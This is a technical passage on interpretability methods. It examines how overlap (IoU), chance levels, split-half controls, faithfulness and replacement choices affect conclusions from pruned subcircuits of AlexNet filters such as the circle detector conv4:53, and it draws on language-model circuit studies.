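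### How much separation was likely from the start

Oriented filters early in the network would partly separate the subcircuits for different rotations, regardless of how conv4:53 used their output. If an arc has no edges near the vertical, a sharply tuned vertical-line filter outputs zero everywhere after its ReLU. Every kernel that takes input from that filter then has an ActGrad score of zero. The kernels leading into the filter also score zero, because no gradient passes back through the ReLU. Pruning for that arc therefore removes both groups.

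In the table, the IoU for line detectors falls to zero at a quarter turn, although the calculation does not involve circles. A filter for grids or tangled hair that used the same eight detectors would have equally separable subcircuits for the two arcs. The objection is even stronger for corners, because each image contains only two line orientations, and two corners 45 degrees apart share neither. A low IoU may therefore show mainly that AlexNet has oriented filters, which was already known.

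The filter for terriers and metal cylinders gives this objection some indirect support. Its two subcircuits used the same first-layer kernels and diverged only in later layers. Photographs of either subject contain edges in many directions, so they activate most of the early filters. An arc on a plain background activates fewer, so how much two subcircuits differ in the early layers may depend as much on the test images as on the filter.

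The result could have been different even though many early filters are oriented. Real filters respond at least weakly to a range of orientations, so the scores would rarely be exactly zero. AlexNet's first layer also contains filters with no preferred orientation, which detect spots of light or dark. A later filter could detect a circle as a ring of these spots and use the same kernels for every arc, like the ring detector in the imagined example. The experiment is evidence that conv4:53 is not wired this way.

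Pruning for a single arc gave a subcircuit that also worked for arcs of other sizes, as long as they had the same rotation. This shows that the method does not simply produce a different subcircuit for every image.

Hamblin and colleagues found that the response was lost at other rotations and that the two subcircuits had a low IoU, as separability requires. If the subcircuit had been shared, the recomputed surface would have kept its high values across all rotations after pruning for one arc, and the second subcircuit would have contained mostly the same kernels as the first. If the response had survived at other rotations despite a low IoU, the filter would have had several sets of kernels that could each produce the response alone. If the response had disappeared despite a high IoU, a few important kernels within a mostly shared subcircuit would have accounted for the difference.

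Two further comparisons would show how much of the separation is specific to conv4:53. The first is to calculate the IoU between the sets of kernels that score above zero for each arc, before any pruning. If it is already close to 0.1, the choice of test images accounts for most of the separation. The second is to run the same test on fourth-layer filters that respond to arcs but do not detect circles. Equally low overlap in those filters would suggest that the separation comes from the layers they share with conv4:53.

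### What two arcs can and cannot establish

Hamblin and colleagues tested one filter, conv4:53, with subcircuits for two arcs and two corners. They chose it because it appeared to detect circles, rather than at random. The experiment shows that a trained filter can have separate wiring for different rotations and shared wiring for different sizes, but it doesn't estimate how many filters are wired this way.

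Both arcs were also at peaks of the surface. Extracting a subcircuit at regular steps of rotation would show whether the kernels change gradually or in jumps. The overlapping responses of curve detectors suggest a gradual change, which would mean that the filter has no fixed number of separate arc detectors and that an IoU below 0.1 applies to a particular pair of rotations.

Tests on single arcs also don't show how the filter responds to a complete circle. In *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis that networks of this kind are sensitive to local pieces of an object's outline but not to its overall shape. If so, conv4:53 might add up the arcs it receives, and a circle cut into four pieces and rearranged could excite it almost as much as an intact one. Running the existing subcircuits on complete circles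 would test whether it adds them up. If it does, a subcircuit for one arc should give only that arc's share of the response to the complete circle. Any other result would show that the arcs interact, for example because one suppresses the response to another.

No one appears to have published a replication of the rotation and size test. Later work has used similar pruning to study other questions. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (2025), for example, extracts a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. Those circuits end at a category label, so they do not show whether a single filter uses the same kernels for two versions of one shape.

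## Measuring the overlap between two subcircuits

The two arc subcircuits of the circle detector conv4:53 had an intersection over union (IoU) below 0.1. Whether that is low depends on how many kernels each subcircuit kept, and on how much two subcircuits overlap when they do the same job.

If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of kernels in the two subcircuits, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

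The intersection over union (IoU) of two subcircuits is the number of kernels in both divided by the number in at least one. Many papers call this the Jaccard index. It is 0 when the subcircuits have no kernels in common and 1 when they are identical. Values in between can look lower than expected, because each unshared kernel in either subcircuit adds to the denominator. For example, two subcircuits of 100 kernels that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33.

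An experimenter can calculate the IoU for each layer or for the whole network. If $A_l$ and $B_l$ are the kernels that the subcircuits keep in layer $l$, the value for the whole network is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_l |A_l \cap B_l|}{\sum_l |A_l \cup B_l|}$$

The overall IoU is an average of the layer values, weighted by the number of kernels in each layer that at least one subcircuit keeps. Suppose a filter has 200 relevant kernels in the first layer and 10,000 in later layers. Each subcircuit keeps all 200 early kernels and 500 later ones, and the two share 25 of the later ones. The IoU is 1 in the first layer, 0.026 in the later layers and 0.19 overall, so the overall figure describes neither part of the network well.

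The measured overlap also depends on whether the experimenter counts components or the connections between them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, extracted circuits for nine tasks from GPT-2 small, a language model. Every pair of circuits had an IoU of about 0.25 or more for components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for connections. In a convolutional network, filters are the components and kernels are the connections. Two subcircuits can use the same filters but different kernels, so an IoU for filters is not comparable with one for kernels.

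### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose each subcircuit is a random selection containing a share $p$ of the relevant kernels. Any given kernel is in both with probability $p^2$, and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. With thousands of kernels, the expected IoU is therefore close to

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, uses the same formula, written as $k/(2N-k)$, where $k$ is the number of connections in each circuit and $N$ is the number in the model. For a filter in a convolutional network, $N$ should include only the kernels with a path to that filter. Counting the rest would understate the density and therefore the chance level.

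When both subcircuits keep more than half of the kernels, they cannot avoid sharing some. The lowest possible IoU is then $2p - 1$.

| Density of each subcircuit | IoU expected by chance | Lowest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 93% | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The arc subcircuits have an IoU below 0.1, but readers cannot tell whether that is above or below chance without knowing the subcircuits' density, the fraction of kernels each one keeps. If each kept 0.5% of the kernels, an IoU of 0.1 would be 40 times the chance level, which would suggest that they share an important core. If each kept half, the same IoU would be less than a third of the chance level, so they would overlap less than two random sets of kernels. The chance level reaches 0.1 at a density of about 18%.

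High overlap in a barely pruned layer is uninformative, as the last row of the table shows. Two subcircuits that each keep 93% of a layer must have an IoU between 0.86 and 1, whatever they compute. This problem affects the circuits that kept almost the whole first layer of the regularised AlexNet. Normalising the scores within each layer reduced the share kept to 35–60%, where the chance level is 0.21–0.43, so a high IoU would be better evidence of sharing.

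Chance levels should also be calculated layer by layer. In the example with 200 early kernels, the overall density of 6.9% gives a chance level of 0.036, and the overall IoU of 0.19 is about five times that. But the subcircuits share 25 kernels in the later layers, exactly the number expected by chance, and all of the excess comes from a layer that neither subcircuit pruned.

Subcircuits of different sizes have an upper limit as well. The IoU cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger, and it reaches that limit only when the larger subcircuit contains the whole of the smaller one. If one keeps 5% of the kernels and the other 10%, the maximum is 0.5. For densities $p$ and $q$, the chance level is

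$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

which is 0.034 in this case. Unequal sizes are likely when an experimenter prunes each circuit to a chosen level of accuracy instead of a fixed size, as Andrade (2025) did for AlexNet's category units.

Differences in size can reverse a comparison with chance. Mahale extracted thousands of circuits for one task in GPT-2 small under different analysis settings, then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. With circuits of all sizes pooled, two extracted circuits led to different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the extracted circuits appeared less consistent than random ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the figures were 27% and 42%, and the extracted circuits were more consistent. This measure differs from IoU,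 but the same problem arises when someone compares the overlap of two arcs at one density with the overlap of two corners at another.

Overlap above chance is easy to achieve and does not show that two subcircuits work in the same way. If two subcircuits each keep 500 of 10,000 kernels at random, they share 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Sharing 40 would be statistically significant, but 92% of each subcircuit's kernels would still be absent from the other. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's connections, for which the IoU expected by chance is 0.01 or less. Pairs of circuits typically had an IoU of 0.05 to 0.15, yet most circuits recovered almost none of the model's performance on another circuit's task.

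### Shared kernels and shared function

Cross-preservation, which is how well a subcircuit extracted for one group of images reproduces the response to another, measures shared function directly. Using the error measure that Hamblin and colleagues apply to subcircuits, the error of subcircuit $A$ on a group of images $D_B$ is

$$E_{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D_B} |f(\theta; x) - f(\bar{\theta}_A; x)|}{\sum_{x \in D_B} f(\theta; x)}$$

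where $f(\theta; x)$ is the full filter's response to image $x$ and $f(\bar{\theta}_A; x)$ is the subcircuit's. The formula assumes that the original responses are positive. An error of 0 is perfect, and a subcircuit that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. There is a separate error for each direction, whereas the IoU is a single number.

Two invented filters show how much the measures can differ. In the first, the *threshold filter*, nine kernels each contribute 1 to the response to either of two images. A tenth contributes 5 to image 1 only, and an eleventh contributes 5 to image 2 only. The bias is −9, and a ReLU follows. The full filter gives 9 + 5 − 9 = 5 for both images. The ten highest-scoring kernels for image 1 are the nine common kernels and the tenth. This subcircuit reproduces the response of 5 to image 1 but gives 9 − 9 = 0 for image 2. The subcircuit for image 2 has the eleventh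 kernel instead of the tenth and likewise gives 0 for image 1, so each subcircuit fails on the other's image even though they share nine of the eleven kernels.

The *balanced filter* has three kernels and no bias. The kernels contribute 3.1, 3 and −3 to the response to image 1, and 3, 3.1 and −3 to the response to image 2, so the full response is 3.1 in both cases. If the experimenter keeps only the highest-scoring kernel for each image, the subcircuit for image 1 is the first kernel and the subcircuit for image 2 is the second. The two subcircuits share no kernels, but each gives 3 for the other's image, about 3% below the full response.

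| Filter | IoU | Error on own image | Error on the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter | 0.82 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced filter | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Trained networks show similar mismatches. Across pairs of tasks, Hanna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between component overlap and cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that one task's circuit recovers on another task. Very low and very high overlap predict the outcome reasonably well, but moderate overlap does not. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds" are "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.58. The first circuit recovered 61% of the performance on the second task, but the second recovered only 20% on the first. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar IoU, 0.64, and worked well in both directions. Hanna and colleagues explain that a few connections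 are crucial, so the outcome depends on which ones two circuits share. They suggest weighting each connection by its score.

Low overlap between circuits that do the same job may be common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections found for one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction for the same group of words also gave different connections. They attribute this to the pruning method having to choose between interchangeable connections, so a small change in the input can change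 which ones it keeps. The same thing happens in the balanced filter.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and removed components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The tests then found differences in both structure and function.

Mahale's circuits had a median IoU of 0.04, and two circuits agreed about as often as chance would predict on which examples they got right. In this case low overlap did accompany different behaviour, although the evidence comes from one model and one task. The two studies give good reason not to infer shared function from high overlap, or different function from low overlap. Both concern language models, which have many alternative routes between components, so kernels in AlexNet may be less interchangeable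 than those components.

A test of cross-preservation should run only the kernels that pruning selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections. In a convolutional network, restoring all the outgoing kernels of each selected filter could similarly make two separate subcircuits look interchangeable.

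### A filter for terriers and metal cylinders

The best-controlled overlap experiment on a convolutional filter uses conv5:9, in the last convolutional layer of the regularised AlexNet. This filter is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to seemingly unrelated kinds of image, in this case terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

Hamblin and colleagues found the filter with an automatic search. For each filter, they collected the 300 highest activations on ImageNet's training photographs, at most one per photograph, and the image patch that produced each one. They then recorded how all the filters in the same layer responded to each patch. If those responses fell into distinct groups, the layer as a whole responded differently to kinds of image that all strongly activated the chosen filter. They looked for groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not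 require the number of clusters to be set in advance, using a minimum cluster size of 10. They rarely found more than two clusters for a filter.

This search favours filters with separable subcircuits. Patches that produce different patterns across the fifth layer must have produced different patterns in the fourth, so they are likely to involve different kernels. The experiment can therefore show that separable subcircuits exist, but not how common they are.

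Hamblin and colleagues extracted subcircuits for each of the two groups of patches at 70 densities, from 50% down to 0.5%. At each density they measured the error on the group used for pruning and on the other group. Both subcircuits still reproduced their own group's activations after most of the kernels were removed. The error on the other group rose earlier, when more kernels remained. If the filter had been detecting a hidden feature common to terriers and cylinders, the two errors should have risen together.

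The comparison uses the kernels left at the lowest density that kept each subcircuit's error on its own group below 0.15. This is a sensible choice because at higher densities each subcircuit contains spare kernels that add to the overlap, and at lower densities it no longer works well on its own group, so low overlap would not mean much. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a stricter one would leave more kernels and probably give a higher IoU. If the two subcircuits reached the cut-off at different densities, their difference in size would also limit the IoU.

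Hamblin and colleagues interpret the heavy overlap in the first layer as shared use of simple edge and spot detectors, and the much lower overlap in later layers as separate computation. The claim of separate computation is well supported, but the evidence for shared detectors is weaker because pruning may have removed very little from the first layer. Repeating the comparison with scores normalised within each layer would help settle whether the detectors are shared.

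They repeated the analysis on conv5:161, a filter that responds to monkey faces and written text, and its subcircuits separated too. They write that the method works for many such filters, but present results only for these two. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) later applied a similar idea to ResNet, another convolutional network. It split polysemantic units into several "virtual" units according to the circuit behind each kind of response.

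### The mixed split

Low overlap between the terrier and cylinder subcircuits could have come from unstable pruning. If pruning kept very different kernels whenever the photographs changed slightly, any two subcircuits would overlap little, as happened with the copying task.

Hamblin and colleagues tested this by pooling the terrier and cylinder patches and randomly splitting them into two halves, so that each half contained both kinds of image. They extracted a subcircuit for each half and repeated the measurements. This time, each subcircuit reproduced the other half's activations about as well as its own half's, and the IoU was high in every layer.

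The control changed only how the images were divided and kept the same filter and pruning method. The low overlap in the main experiment must therefore come largely from the difference between terriers and cylinders. The control is more useful than the chance level because it shows how much overlap the method finds when two subcircuits perform the same function.

The comparison is not quite even, though. A subcircuit for a mixed half has to handle both kinds of image, so it may need more kernels to bring its error below 0.15, and a higher density raises the IoU by itself. Splitting the terrier patches into two halves would avoid this problem, since both subcircuits would then be as specialised as those in the main experiment. Repeating the random split many times would also show how often a random division gives an IoU as low as the division into terriers and cylinders does.

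Other research confirms that circuits in vision networks can depend heavily on the images used to extract them. To reduce this dependence, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each image from the set with a probability of 60%, extract a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the components that appear in more than 95% of the runs. In ResNet-101, the resulting circuits identified their own category in 95% of ImageNet images using 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits reached at most 83% of images, using 70% of the channels. When they extracted both kinds of circuit again from unusual images of the same categories, the circuits from their method generally had a higher IoU with their originals than ordinary circuits had with theirs.

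The same procedure could identify the stable kernels in each subcircuit for conv5:9. Comparing only those kernels would remove much of the noise from the IoU, although the two stable sets might differ in size.

### Applying the control to the circle detector

This control matters more in the circle experiment than in the terrier experiment, because each arc subcircuit comes from a single image. Adding up scores over many images averages out the peculiarities of any one of them. With a single drawing, a few pixels could determine which of two kernels with nearly equal scores stays in the subcircuit.

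An experimenter could test whether pruning for a single image is stable by extracting subcircuits for two drawings of the same arc, one of them shifted by a pixel or rotated by one degree. If the IoU of these subcircuits were 0.8, an IoU below 0.1 for two clearly different rotations would be strong evidence of separate kernels. But if the nearly identical drawings also gave an IoU below 0.1, the low overlap between different rotations would be evidence only that the pruning is unstable.

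Comparing two sizes would be even more informative. The arc subcircuits also respond to other sizes, which is evidence of cross-preservation, but Hamblin and colleagues do not report extracting a second subcircuit at another size and measuring its overlap with the first. If the filter uses shared kernels for different sizes and separate kernels for different rotations, the IoU at the same density should be much higher for two sizes than for two rotations.

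The closest equivalent to the mixed split would use two groups of arcs, one at the first rotation and one at the second, with the same wide range of sizes in each. After extracting a subcircuit for each group, the experimenter would pool all the arcs, divide them at random into two new groups and extract a subcircuit for each of those. Hamblin and colleagues measured the loss of response at other rotations by running the subcircuits, so that result doesn't depend on any of these controls. The controls would show whether the low IoU adds anything to that evidence.

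### What to report with an IoU

Readers can interpret an IoU when it is reported with the density of each subcircuit, the IoU expected by chance at those densities, the IoU between two subcircuits extracted from random halves of the same images (the split-half IoU), and the cross-preservation in both directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) does part of this for language models, reporting the average and spread of the Jaccard index over many extractions and how often each circuit's output differs from the full model's.

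The invented results below all have an IoU of 0.08 between the subcircuits for two arcs, but they support different conclusions. The split-half IoU is measured on arcs at the same rotation. The error when one arc's subcircuit is tested on the other arc is the same in both directions.

| Density | Chance level | Split-half IoU | Error on the other arc | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.9 | Separate subcircuits with a small shared core |
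| 15% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.9 | Separate subcircuits that share no more than chance |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | Interchangeable kernels, with no sign of separate function |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.9 | Different function, but the choice of kernels is too unstable to interpret the IoU |

All of these figures except cross-preservation should be given for each layer. In the first row, the small shared core could consist entirely of first-layer edge detectors, or it could include kernels that feed directly into the circle detector. Only the second would suggest that the filter combines the two arcs through some of the same final connections.

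## Checking that the pruned subcircuit is the one the network uses

A pruned subcircuit can give the right response to an arc but compute it differently from the full network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an extracted circuit computes a response the way the full network does, and a matching output is only partial evidence of it. Some circuits for image categories classify their category better than the full network does, so they can't be computing exactly the same thing.

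Experimenters usually test two simpler properties, sufficiency and necessity. A set of kernels is sufficient for a response if it reproduces the response with every other kernel removed, and necessary if removing it from the intact network eliminates the response. Two duplicate kernels that can each activate a filter are individually sufficient but not necessary, while the reverse is true if the filter responds only when both are active.

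Hamblin and colleagues tested whether each arc subcircuit is sufficient for the filter's response to that arc by running the subcircuit on its own. They do not report removing a subcircuit from the intact AlexNet, so whether it is necessary for that response remains untested. Removing all the kernels outside an arc's subcircuit did abolish the response to arcs at other rotations, so some of those kernels must be necessary for responding to the other arcs.

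### Routes that open during pruning

Suppose a filter adds the outputs of two earlier filters, A and B. For one image, A outputs 2, while B receives 2 and −3 from its two kernels, as in the earlier ReLU example, and outputs 0. The total is 2. If pruning removes both A and the inhibitory kernel of B, then B outputs 2 and the total is unchanged. The pruned network has zero error on this image, but its response comes entirely from B, which was silent in the intact network.

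Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can happen on a large scale. They wanted to find critical pathways, small sets of neurons that carry the important information about an image to the output. They call a neuron dead for an image if its activation is zero. To show what the usual goal of pruning allows, they designed an algorithm to fail. It repeatedly estimated the effect of removing each neuron and removed the one with the smallest nonzero effect. This protected the dead neurons, which ordinary pruning would remove first, and each removal could switch some of them on.

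They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When 10% of the neurons remained, about 69% of those had been dead in the intact network. That figure shows how badly pruning can go wrong while preserving the output, but not how badly it usually does. A published method, distillation guided routing, is a fairer test. It gives each neuron an adjustable gate and tunes the gates so that most close while the output stays the same. When all gates started open, about 8% of the selected neurons had been dead in the intact network. When the gates started at random values, the selected neurons matched the originally active ones less closely.

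Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximised the output of the reduced networks. For a photograph of figs, the images generated from the networks made by their deliberately bad algorithm were close to noise, even though those networks gave the right output for the photograph itself.

Their remedy is to score every neuron on the intact network with a formula like ActGrad's, which gives dead neurons a score of zero, and keep the highest-scoring ones. With only 2% of the neurons left, the generated image still contained figs.

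Hamblin and colleagues' arc experiment already includes most of this remedy, because they scored kernels once, on the intact network. They warn, citing Khakzar and colleagues, that FORCE could drift from the original response. Kernels leading into and out of a completely silent filter score zero under ActGrad, so they can enter the subcircuit only if the experimenter keeps more kernels than have positive scores.

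The remedy is weaker for filters than for single neurons, because a filter can be active at one position in its map and silent at another. Its kernels then have positive scores, and removing the inhibitory ones could activate the silent positions. The finding about size has a further weakness, because the scores came from one arc but Hamblin and colleagues ran the subcircuit on arcs of other sizes. On those arcs, pruning could activate a filter that is silent in the intact network, so the preserved response might come partly from a route that the network doesn't use at that size.

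An experimenter can check this by recording every filter's activation map in the intact network and in the pruned subcircuit for each test arc. Wherever a value is zero in the intact network but positive in the subcircuit, the experimenter sets it to zero in the subcircuit and measures the final response again. If the subcircuit still responds to arcs of other sizes, that response doesn't depend on routes opened by pruning.

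### Many subcircuits for one response

Even a subcircuit that uses only active filters may be one of many that would work. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then ran every possible circuit as a standalone network. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

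These are toy networks, and a circuit counted as valid if it gave the right yes-or-no answers, which is easier than reproducing a filter's exact activation. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a small network learned several tasks at once, although the effect levelled off after four tasks. AlexNet's filters feed into many later filters, so they might also have fewer valid explanations, but nobody appears to have tested this.

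The problem also occurs in a trained language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, extracted circuits from GPT-2 for a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%. Two random circuits of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 1.9%.

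Chen and colleagues explain this by the many ways that different sets of kernels can reach the same sum. For example, six kernels that contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and −5 add up to 10. The kernels contributing 1, 4 and 5 also add up to 10, and so do those contributing 2, 3 and 5, although these two sets share only one kernel. The number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of kernels, so close matches become common in large networks.

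A subcircuit for one arc has to match only one number, so many different subcircuits could work. That alone doesn't explain the low overlap, because ActGrad ranks the kernels by score instead of trying different sets until one fits. The same image and density always give the same subcircuit, and two arcs give different subcircuits only if their kernel scores differ.

Small differences in the scores could still matter. Chen and colleagues tested a deterministic method that, like ActGrad, estimates each connection's effect from gradients. The method selected different connections when they changed only the names in the sentences, which should not affect how the task works. In an image network, Khakzar and colleagues compared activation times gradient with a score that averages the gradient as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. The two scores agreed best near the output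 and less well in earlier layers. Nobody has published a control for AlexNet's arcs equivalent to the mixed-split control that Hamblin and colleagues ran on the terrier filter.

More seriously, conv4:53 may have a shared subcircuit that ActGrad did not select. To look for one, the experimenter can add each kernel's scores for the two arcs and extract a single subcircuit at the density used for one arc. If this subcircuit reproduces the filter's responses to both arcs, shared kernels are sufficient. If the wiring is separate, reproducing both responses should take almost twice as many kernels as reproducing one. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, because ranking kernels by score can miss a combination that works.

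Requiring the subcircuit to match more of the filter's behaviour would also leave fewer alternative subcircuits. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the lowest IoU between runs was 0.064 when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match all of GPT-2's predicted probabilities. For arcs, an experimenter could extract each subcircuit using several sizes of the same arc, or require it to match the filter's whole activation map.

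A subcircuit that matches the full network on the test images may not match it on inputs between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits that a verification program had proved would stay close to the full network throughout a small range of inputs. The two kinds were similar in size, but the circuits checked on samples were much less robust. Such proofs currently work only for small networks. For AlexNet, an experimenter could extract the subcircuit using one grid of rotations and sizes, then test it at points between those on the grid. This would also reveal some of the thin streaks that response surfaces can contain.

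Anani and colleagues extract the circuit repeatedly from subsamples of the images. With their main settings for image networks, they can certify that each selected component would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced one image. When they applied the method to digital watches, it dropped channels that responded mainly to hands and wrists. The method needs a set of images to subsample, so an experimenter studying a single arc would need a set of slightly shifted drawings of it. The guarantee covers only stability, so a method that makes the same mistake on every set of drawings would still pass.

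### What takes the place of a removed kernel

Setting a kernel to zero is one of several ways to remove it. If $S$ is the set of kernels that the experimenter keeps in filter $c$, the filter's map becomes

$$\tilde{A}_c = b_c + \sum_{k \in S} w_{c,k} * A_k + \sum_{k \notin S} r_{c,k}$$

where $r_{c,k}$ replaces the map that the removed kernel would have produced. Zero replacement sets it to 0. Mean replacement uses the kernel's average map over a set of reference images, and resampled replacement uses its map for one other image.

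*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary value to set a component to, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Khakzar and colleagues defend zero for networks with ReLUs, where a positive activation means a feature is present and zero means it is absent. Their argument partly applies to kernels, since a kernel contributes zero wherever its input channel is zero. But setting thousands of kernels to zero makes almost every feature absent at once, a state that no ordinary photograph would produce, though an arc on a plain background comes closer to it.

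A language-model experiment shows how replacing activations with zero can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages, or with their values from other questions, also had almost no effect, because the activations barely changed between questions. The model's preference depended on this constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular capital.

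A kernel that makes the same contribution to every arc could also score highly for all of them and appear in every subcircuit. This would raise the overlap, but the increase would not be evidence of how the filter handles rotation.

The choice of replacement also changes the saliency score. For a replacement $r$ other than zero, ActGrad's first-order estimate becomes

$$S_r = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|(a_{h,w} - r_{h,w})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

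In the earlier example, the three kernels contributed 4, 0 and −1 for image 1, and 0, 5 and −1 for image 2. Their average contributions are 2, 2.5 and −1. Keeping the two highest-scoring kernels gives the following subcircuits.

| Replacement | Scores for image 1 | Scores for image 2 | Kernels kept for image 1 | Kernels kept for image 2 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 5, 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.33 |
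| Mean of the two images | 2, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2.5, 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

With zero replacement, each subcircuit fails on the other image. With mean replacement, kernels 1 and 2 reproduce both responses exactly, because kernel 3 stays fixed at −1. Whether the filter appears to use separate subcircuits or a shared one therefore depends on the replacement method. Kernel 2 contributes nothing to the response to image 1, but it has the highest mean-replacement score for that image because it is usually active, so replacing its zero contribution with its average would raise the response.

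A silent kernel should not count as part of the route when we test whether two arcs send their signals through the same kernels, which favours zero over the mean of many arcs as the reference. A blank image may be better than either. Biases can produce activity even when the image is blank, so subtracting each kernel's response to a blank image would remove constant contributions without making silent kernels look important. If kernel 3 also contributed −1 for a blank image, and the other two kernels contributed nothing, the scores would be 4, 0, 0 for one arc and 0, 5, 0 for the other, and no kernel would score above zero for both.

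Images of other arcs are also a poor source of resampled values. In the imagined four-arc detector, suppose the experimenter keeps the top-arc kernels, shows the top arc, and gives the remaining kernels the values they have for the right arc. The response is 2 instead of 1, because the filter receives signals from both arcs.

In language models, the value used to replace a removed connection can greatly change the resulting circuit. Chen and colleagues tested connections in sequence and removed those with little effect. At the same threshold, their circuits averaged 353 connections when removed connections took their values from altered sentences, and 2,195 when they were set to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that zero replacement required keeping more components than mean replacement did. But in *Circuit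 Compositions* (2024), zero and mean replacement gave similar results for one group of text-editing tasks and different results for another.

Tests using mean and resampled values can also give different results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested a published circuit and found lower faithfulness with resampled values than with means. The difference was statistically significant when the test removed components but not when it removed connections, which are the closer equivalent of kernels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean replacement but acknowledges that it can put a model into unusual states and remove variation that the model depends on. For example, averaging the maps for many arcs would produce a faint mixture of them all, unlike the map for any one arc.

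These results may not carry over to AlexNet. The components of a language model add their outputs to a running total that later components take as input, so zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb many others. AlexNet has no such running total. Nobody appears to have compared zero, mean and resampled replacement for the arc subcircuits, so it is unknown how the choice affects their overlap. Repeating the extraction with blank-image values would be a small change to the original experiment.

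### Removing the subcircuit from the intact network

The complementary test is to remove only the subcircuit for one arc from the full network and measure the whole response surface again. If the wiring is separate, the response should disappear at that arc's rotation for every size, but remain at other rotations.

| Test image | Either detector, intact | Four-arc detector without its top-arc kernels | Ring detector without its top-arc kernels |
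|---|---|---|---|
| Top arc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arc halfway between top and right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right arc | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Complete circle | 4 | 3 | 0 |

This test can expose a misleading sufficiency result. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), another language-model study, compared an extracted circuit with a set of components whose importance scores were close to zero. In several languages, the low-scoring components preserved the most accuracy when everything else was set to zero. But removing them from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that they did well alone because they were redundant or because zeroing everything else also removed components that interfered with them.

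Kernels shared by several rotations would complicate the test in AlexNet. If the arc subcircuits keep almost the whole first layer, as some whole-filter circuits did, removing one subcircuit would eliminate the response to every arc. The experimenter should remove only the kernels unique to one arc's subcircuit, or leave the first layer intact. Removing the second arc's kernels in the same way serves as a control, because each removal should eliminate the response to its own arc but not to the other. A control that removes random kernels is easier to pass, as Yavuz's capital-city experiment shows.

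Measuring both rotations also matters because a drop in the target response is weak evidence by itself. *Query Circuits* (2025) extracted circuits for single inputs to language models, much as Hamblin and colleagues extracted subcircuits for single arcs. The models performed badly without these circuits, which suggests that the circuits carried critical information. But some of the circuits also performed badly alone. In those cases, neither the circuit nor the rest of the model contained everything the full model needed.

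If the response survives removing the subcircuit, the network may still have been using it, because other routes can preserve the output. Chen and colleagues identified three connections in GPT-2 that gave the right name 86.7% of the time on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which would suggest that none of them mattered, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

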